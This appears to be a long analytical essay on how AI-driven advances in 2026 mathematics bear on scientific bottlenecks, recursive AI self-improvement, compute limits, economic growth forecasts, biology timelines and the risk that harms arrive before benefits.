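Formalising proofs has changed most. Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that an Anthropic model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem before the project he was leading could finish. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the Riemann proof alone is probably longer than all the Lean code people have written. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

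Speed has drawbacks here too, because later proofs reuse the definitions in a library, and a badly chosen definition becomes harder to replace as more code depends on it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but fear that formalising everything as quickly as possible would do lasting damage.

Reading is much slower. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026). At 50 pages every working day, reading it would take about 20 years.

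The October papers were shorter but also hard to follow. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no efficient algorithm can improve even slightly on the known approximations. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for much of her career, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her complaints and adds that almost nobody had yet understood any of the new proofs.

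AI can shorten this queue too. Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for two of the proof's key properties, and it assembled them from claims scattered through the paper. Her colleague Lance Fortnow got a better-written version of the whole proof from Claude, according to an October post by theHigherGeometer. The post also quotes a prediction that people will eventually read the proofs, correct them where necessary and publish clear accounts, but that this will take time.

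In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm that finds the lowest-weight set of links connecting all the points of a network. According to Aaronson, AI generated the main ideas, and the three researchers verified and simplified the argument before posting it.

Credit is becoming harder to assign. Moshkovitz found many of the citations in the Unique Games paper irrelevant, so it is hard to see whose earlier work the paper uses. Mathematicians have also begun to release Lean code as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. One mathematician held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it, according to a September post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

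How much this queue slows discovery depends on what counts as a discovery. If it means a correct theorem, almost all the work is now information work. The share s in the weak-link formula is then close to 1, and at σ = 0.5 an s of 99% would allow a hundredfold gain. If a discovery also requires people to understand it, human attention remains a scarce input and the gain is much smaller. Cohn (2026) defends this stricter definition in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, arguing that answers cannot be separated from understanding because people who lack understanding do not know what to ask next.

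### Four things that stay scarce

DeBardeleben expects that when reasoning becomes cheap, four other things will limit science: selection (deciding which questions deserve attention), physical access (getting the experiment or measurement that would test an idea), validation (working out which claims the evidence supports) and institutional choice (deciding whether to act on those claims and who is responsible for the outcome).

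Mathematics needs no physical access, and proof checkers now do much of the validation. Choosing problems has been easy so far because mathematicians had spent decades collecting well-stated open problems, and OpenAI could pose thousands of them to its model. Finding good new questions may be harder to automate. DeBardeleben cites an experiment in which an AI system generated ideas by linking scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding concepts, but they no longer took it further from its starting point.

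Institutional choice is already causing conflict. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration in September that Terence Tao published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They agreed that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but objected that companies harm the discipline by using those problems as benchmarks. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians before its October release and has promised to fund workshops on understanding the results.

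### Is the lack of experiments the reason?

The speed of mathematics fits the view that physical steps hold other fields back, but mathematics also differs in that a computer can often check whether an answer is right. This makes both the research and the training of AI easier, because a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from the attempts that pass. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, suggests that OpenAI's system might depend on Lean and machine-generated training data in a field where answers are verifiable, and might have no general ability beyond that field. He points out that the company had revealed almost nothing about the method.

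Some evidence counts against the strongest version of this objection. A general-purpose model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and in August OpenAI's model found its arguments before writing the Lean proofs. But that model may have learned to find them by training on problems with checkable answers, so Marcus's doubt about other fields remains reasonable.

Comparing different kinds of research helps to separate the two explanations.

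| Research | Physical steps | How researchers check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | None | Exactly, often within hours |
| Macroeconomic theory | None | Against limited data, with long disagreements |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein mixtures | Mixing and measuring | Exactly, once per round of experiments |
| A drug for Alzheimer's disease | Laboratory work and trials | In patients, over years |

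If physical steps were the only obstacle, macroeconomic theory should speed up about as much as mathematics. If it doesn't, how well results can be checked must matter too. Economists have no equivalent of the degree–diameter table, so progress in their field is hard to measure. The Ginkgo project could check its results exactly but still depended on physical tests. It found a cheaper way to make one protein, which is useful but far less dramatic than hundreds of solved problems.

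The two explanations also overlap. A biology model gets clear feedback only as fast as cells grow or patients respond, so physical steps slow down its training as well as its use. AI companies have also put a lot of effort into mathematics, partly because it is a convenient benchmark. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that research can speed up enormously when it needs no physical experiments and answers are easy to check, but they do not show how much faster biology would become if robots made its experiments cheap.

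### Do the new algorithms make simulation cheaper?

Better algorithms could help other sciences by letting engineers and chemists run more simulations on the same computers. But in October, Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's new results. One result was a faster Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is part of many simulations. The October version reduced the number of steps from the usual n log n to about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, and Aaronson did not expect anyone to use it soon.

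The new algorithm for connecting a network shows why a major theoretical advance can make little practical difference. The best earlier method took about n × α(n) steps, and the new one takes about n. Theorists had wanted to remove the factor α(n) for decades, but it grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for any network a computer could store. Such results also ignore fixed overheads, which can make a theoretically faster method slower in practice.

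Other results were never likely to speed up calculation. VP ≠ VNP means that a certain computational shortcut does not exist. The Navier–Stokes proof concerns the equations engineers use for airflow, but it does not improve the turbulence models that limit the accuracy of airflow simulations. For now, faster simulation comes mostly from neural networks trained to approximate the output of older programs, like those in Manso and colleagues' comparisons.

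Aaronson still expects practical benefits once mathematicians understand the clever ideas in the new papers and apply them elsewhere. The slow work of reading proofs could therefore delay progress in other sciences too, unless AI systems also find the applications.

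## What the bottlenecks imply for takeoff speed

AI research resembles mathematics more than medicine because it takes place almost entirely on computers, and researchers can often measure quickly whether a new method works. AI could therefore speed up its own development without waiting for wet-lab experiments or clinical trials. Applying better AI to drugs, materials and factories is a separate process that faces the physical and institutional limits described in earlier sections.

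### How AI research could feed itself

Better AI helps people find better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *intelligence explosion* for a feedback loop of this kind that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The team includes the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

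The process has to overcome diminishing returns, since good ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with r, the number of times the efficiency of algorithms doubles when research effort doubles. If AI did all the research, progress would keep speeding up as long as r stayed above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

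AI does not yet do all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that also covers partial automation. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × a × c > 1

Here a is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%, and c is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Suppose r is 1.5 and a × c is 0.5, so r × a × c is 0.75. A 10% gain in efficiency then leads to a further gain of 7.5%, which leads to one of about 5.6%, and the gains shrink toward zero. If a × c were 0.8, r × a × c would be 1.2 and each gain would lead to a larger one.

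Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a 15% rise in AI research productivity for each point gained on an index of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents launched, and they think this figure is rising. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, 9% per point compounds to a threefold rise in research productivity each year, and 15% to a sevenfold rise. The threshold is uncertain because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that range from about threefold to tenfold a year.

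### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

AI companies test new ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If AI supplied unlimited researchers while the number of chips stayed the same, experiments could become the bottleneck. How soon that happens depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of computing, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing power will buy much more of it per researcher. If a 10% rise in relative wages leads the company to buy 20% more computing power per researcher, σ is about 2.

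Their two versions of the model gave opposite results. In one, σ is 2.58, so researchers and computing power can easily replace each other. In the other, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The versions give different results because they measure different things. The first measures raw computing power, which became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of their spending, the usual sign of a high σ. The second measures experiments close to the size of the company's best model, and those models grew faster than chips got cheaper. If computing becomes 10 times cheaper but the best model needs 1,000 times as much of it, one full-size test costs 100 times as much. By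 this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers but took up a growing share of spending, which suggests that companies could not replace them with more thinking by researchers.

Neither estimate is reliable. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. Based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant. The assumption also conflicts with an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. In that later paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, Cunningham and colleagues call the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

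Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 that computing power would become a serious limit only late in an intelligence explosion. A σ below 1 limits the speed of progress, but that limit may be high. If labour takes half the research budget, then under the weak-link formula unlimited free labour would double the pace at σ = 0.5 and multiply it by 16 at σ = 0.8. Abundant AI researchers could also get more out of the same chips by designing experiments carefully, running them at a small scale and stopping the unpromising ones early.

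The usual reply is that a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu add that more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments of a given size with the same computing power, but if it also uses those algorithms to train a more powerful flagship model, it can run no more full-size tests than before.

Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, consider the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and may get better at this. Time is a separate limit, since a big training run can take three months or more. A company could avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but it is unclear how much an existing model can be improved. It is therefore plausible that the limit comes late, as Davidson argues, but nobody has measured σ well enough to establish this.

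### What AI companies have measured

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached a record high, but the company had also acquired much more computing power.

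An agent workday measures how long the software runs rather than how much it gets done. When agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, people had to step in at least once more than half the time. Agents also did very little of the high-level planning. Chan and colleagues report a faster change at Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

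The tasks that remain with people matter more than the number of agents. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of improvement that a count of agent workdays combines. AI can do the same tasks with less computing power, or take over tasks that only people could do before. If all the tasks are necessary, efficiency gains add less and less until AI takes over some of the human tasks. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so it cannot settle the dispute about chips.

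One episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are already scarce. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power used by experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers switched to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall, so they evidently had other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as AI removes other bottlenecks.

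Randomised trials have found less benefit from AI than company data suggest. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software they knew well, with AI allowed on a random half. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a February 2026 update with newer tools, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where it would have helped most.

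These trials tested ordinary programming with tools older than today's, so they are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research now. But they do show that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. This casts doubt on the 9% figure from Cunningham and colleagues, which is based on engineers' reported gains.

A large speedup in engineering also produces a smaller speedup in AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an online essay, estimates that AI made engineers at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The gain shrinks because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

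### Faster AI research without faster growth

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI companies improve algorithms, from broad ones that are useful in the wider economy. AI needs only the narrow kind to speed up its own improvement. It could become extremely good at making training more efficient, and at mathematics and programming, while improving much more slowly at work where mistakes are hard to detect, a pattern that the proofs of 2026 fit.

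Chan and colleagues also see reason to expect such a gap, because models get quick feedback in programming and mathematics but not in biology. They accept that even an AI better than people at all mental work might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time.

AI research may also speed up in spurts. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. AI could quickly exhaust such improvements, and further acceleration would then have to wait for progress on parts of the process where AI helps less. Income from AI products can extend a spurt by paying for more chips and data, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that feedback to be slower.

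### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

Jones and Tonetti give the most detailed forecasts for the wider economy. In their model, machines and people perform a fixed set of necessary tasks, and σ is well below 1. Machines improve quickly while people hardly improve at any given task, so growth depends on moving tasks from people to machines. New ideas make machines better, which leads to more automation, higher output and more spending on research.

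Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Their estimate of the share of tasks that machines do comes from ChatGPT, which they asked to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. The results depend heavily on those answers. Machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people in the main results, but the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points if ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one.

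Jones and Tonetti then project two futures. In one, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Jones called this second path "Moore's Law Everywhere" in a May 2026 talk, where his figures were higher than those in the paper's March draft.

| Forecast | March 2026 draft | May 2026 talk |
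|---|---|---|
| Past pattern continues: income per person in 2060, compared with steady 2% growth | +13% | +15% |
| Moore's law everywhere: growth in 2030 | 6.1% a year | 7.3% a year |
| Moore's law everywhere: growth in 2040 | 9.6% a year | 13.0% a year |

The difference between the futures comes mostly from how quickly machines take over tasks. The March draft gives an approximate test for whether growth eventually explodes:

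Φ = (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is the yearly rate at which people get better at their tasks, x is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. With h = 0.5%, σ = 0.3 and g = 3%, Φ is just under 1 at the historical automation rate (x = 1.7%) and about 2 at the computer industry's rate (x ≈ 4%).

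Even then, the explosion takes decades. In the March draft, income on the fast path becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the tasks. Infinite income is impossible, so the model no longer applies at that point. If machines can never do 3% of the tasks, growth speeds up for a time and then falls back towards the slow rate at which people improve. On the historical path, the economy looks almost the same for 75 years whether or not machines will eventually do every task, so we could not tell from the next few decades of data which case is true.

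The forecasts have been sensitive to such choices from the start. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI* summarises a February 2026 talk in which Jones and Tonetti put explosive growth about 75 years away. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published a related essay by Jones, concludes from his work that AI's effect on growth will be modest for a decade or two. That conclusion fits the historical path well, but not the path on which growth exceeds 7% in 2030.

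### Would automation really be so slow?

Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that the model contains little specific to AI. New ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, but companies have strong incentives to work on whichever task is holding them back. The model also has no separate process by which AI improves AI, because it treats all ideas as one stock. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human labour force. He was writing about an earlier draft with only modest forecasts, but most of his objections also apply to the later versions.

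The point about incentives is strong, since scarce tasks command high prices and attract research. But research does not always overcome a bottleneck. Drug companies have had strong incentives to shorten trials and predict which drugs will work, yet they still lose most of their candidates in Phase II. Coey also acknowledges that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them.

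The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% on Jones's fastest path. He thinks nearly all of the difference comes from assumptions about when robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects this around 2030 and reads Jones's slower path as implying the 2040s or later. He also points out that the model's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of recent AI.

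Bayesian Investor also questions the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti defend it by treating inventions as new ways to do old tasks. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. This defense works well for farming but less well for an economy in which people stop needing some tasks. Jones's examples of work that may stay human for decades include rewiring an old building and caring for a confused patient at night. Bayesian Investor replies that machines will soon do whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that growth can continue without the others.

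Bayesian Investor discusses the later version, which has a σ of 0.2, and considers σ almost irrelevant once the scarce inputs are no longer human. This goes too far, because energy or land could also limit output, and a low σ would make the shortage worse. The robot forecast is the least certain part of the argument because it extends a trend in computer tasks to physical ones, and laboratory robots still handle only a limited range of experiments. But Jones and Tonetti's historical rates are no better as evidence about robots that can learn new tasks, so a date between the two forecasts would not be surprising.

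### Decades of biology in a few years

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years start when AI is more capable than top scientists in most fields and runs in millions of copies. He lists four bottlenecks, which are the slow pace of experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits that restrict what people may do. He expects these to hold AI back at first, and expects AI to find ways around many of them later.

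He mainly argues that much of the progress in biology depends on a few powerful tools, such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing. Small groups of talented people invented many of them, sometimes years after the necessary knowledge was available. If so, more intelligence could produce such inventions much faster, and each would make later experiments easier. He also thinks that trials take so long partly because most drugs work only slightly better than existing treatments, and that the benefit of a very effective drug would be clear sooner.

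In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. They separate inventing a method from developing products and from the time people and organisations need to change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around the new technology, which took about 40 years. Adoption is slower still where errors are dangerous. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when used in hospitals.

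The 2026 results in mathematics support Amodei's view of how capable AI would become, but they are not evidence against a theory of slow adoption, because proving a theorem doesn't require customers or regulatory approval. AlphaFold is a better test, since it is the kind of breakthrough tool he has in mind. After its release, basic research shifted only moderately towards proteins whose structures it had newly predicted, and early drug research showed no detectable shift. A single tool can evidently leave most other steps as slow as before. Amodei would answer that AI will produce many such tools, including better ways to run experiments and trials.

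Research can make up for slow trials only if it does not require many of them in sequence. Trials and review currently take an average of 10.5 years. At that pace, a company cannot finish one drug and use the results to design a second within a decade. It can only run more projects in parallel. For biology to make 50 years of progress in ten, either trials must get much shorter or most of the progress must come from work that does not depend on their results.

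### How fast could laboratories grow?

The pace also depends on how quickly people can build laboratories and robots. As an invented example, take an experimental science in which information work accounts for 60% of the cost, and suppose AI makes all of it free. Robots could eventually do part of the remaining 40%. The rest, a share n of the original cost, stays limited because it requires patients, say, or an official's decision. If laboratories and robots reach k times their original capacity, the weak-link formula with σ = 0.5 gives

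speed of progress = 1 / ((0.4 − n)/k + n)

At the start k is 1, so progress immediately becomes 2.5 times as fast whatever n is. The table shows what happens as capacity grows. The last column gives the total progress over the decade, in years at the old pace.

| Share that stays limited (n) | Capacity doubles every | Speed after 5 years | Speed after 10 years | Progress in the first decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
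| 20% | 5 years | 3.3 times | 4.0 times | 33 years |
| 20% | 1 year | 4.8 times | 5.0 times | 45 years |
| 5% | 5 years | 4.4 times | 7.3 times | 46 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 8.9 times | 16 times | 91 years |
| 5% | 1 year | 16 times | 20 times | 140 years |

If a fifth of the original work stays limited, no amount of building can make progress more than five times as fast. Even instant construction would give only 50 years of progress in the decade, the bottom of Amodei's range. If only 5% stays limited, construction speed matters far more, and doubling capacity every year instead of every five years triples the decade's progress.

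A doubling time of one or two years is very short for laboratories, but not for every kind of equipment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI chips, adjusted for their power, has been doubling about every seven months. Chips are a standard product with very rich customers, unlike the equipment a laboratory builds for its own experiments.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that once machines do all human labour, construction delays and scarce resources cannot prevent rapid growth. It treats a forecast of slow growth as a forecast that full automation will not happen. This may well be right for factories. In medicine, however, part of n is the time a disease takes to develop, which would remain even if robots did every job in the hospital.

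The example is very sensitive to σ. If σ is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the highest possible speeds fall from 5 and 20 times to 1.7 and 2.7 times. The example also ignores diminishing returns, which would slow progress, and any improvement in the choice of experiments, which would speed it up.

### Harms may arrive sooner than benefits

Weak links can slow AI's benefits more than its harms. Jones points out that large benefits require improving nearly every link in a chain, while breaking one link can be enough to do great damage. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

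In the weak-link formula, impairing one task can lower output far more than improving it can raise output. Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and σ is 0.5. Making one task infinitely productive raises output by only 11%. Cutting one task to a tenth of its normal level lowers output by 47%. A lower σ makes the gain smaller and the loss larger, so the low σ that leads Jones to expect slow growth also makes sabotage more dangerous.

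Chan and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI, so defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

Some harms also depend on slow physical steps. Someone who wants to make a virus needs materials and laboratory skill, and in the 2025 trial with novices, AI made no detectable difference to the number who completed the core tasks. The need for materials and skill gives some protection against untrained people using the models of that time, but much less against trained scientists or attacks that need only a computer. The formula also leaves out backup systems, which can keep one failure from stopping everything.

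Jones concludes that governments should prepare during the years before the large gains arrive. In his talk, he values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. On this basis, he considers spending $100 billion on AI safety, about a third of 1% of American output, easy to justify. He acknowledges that the calculation leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk.
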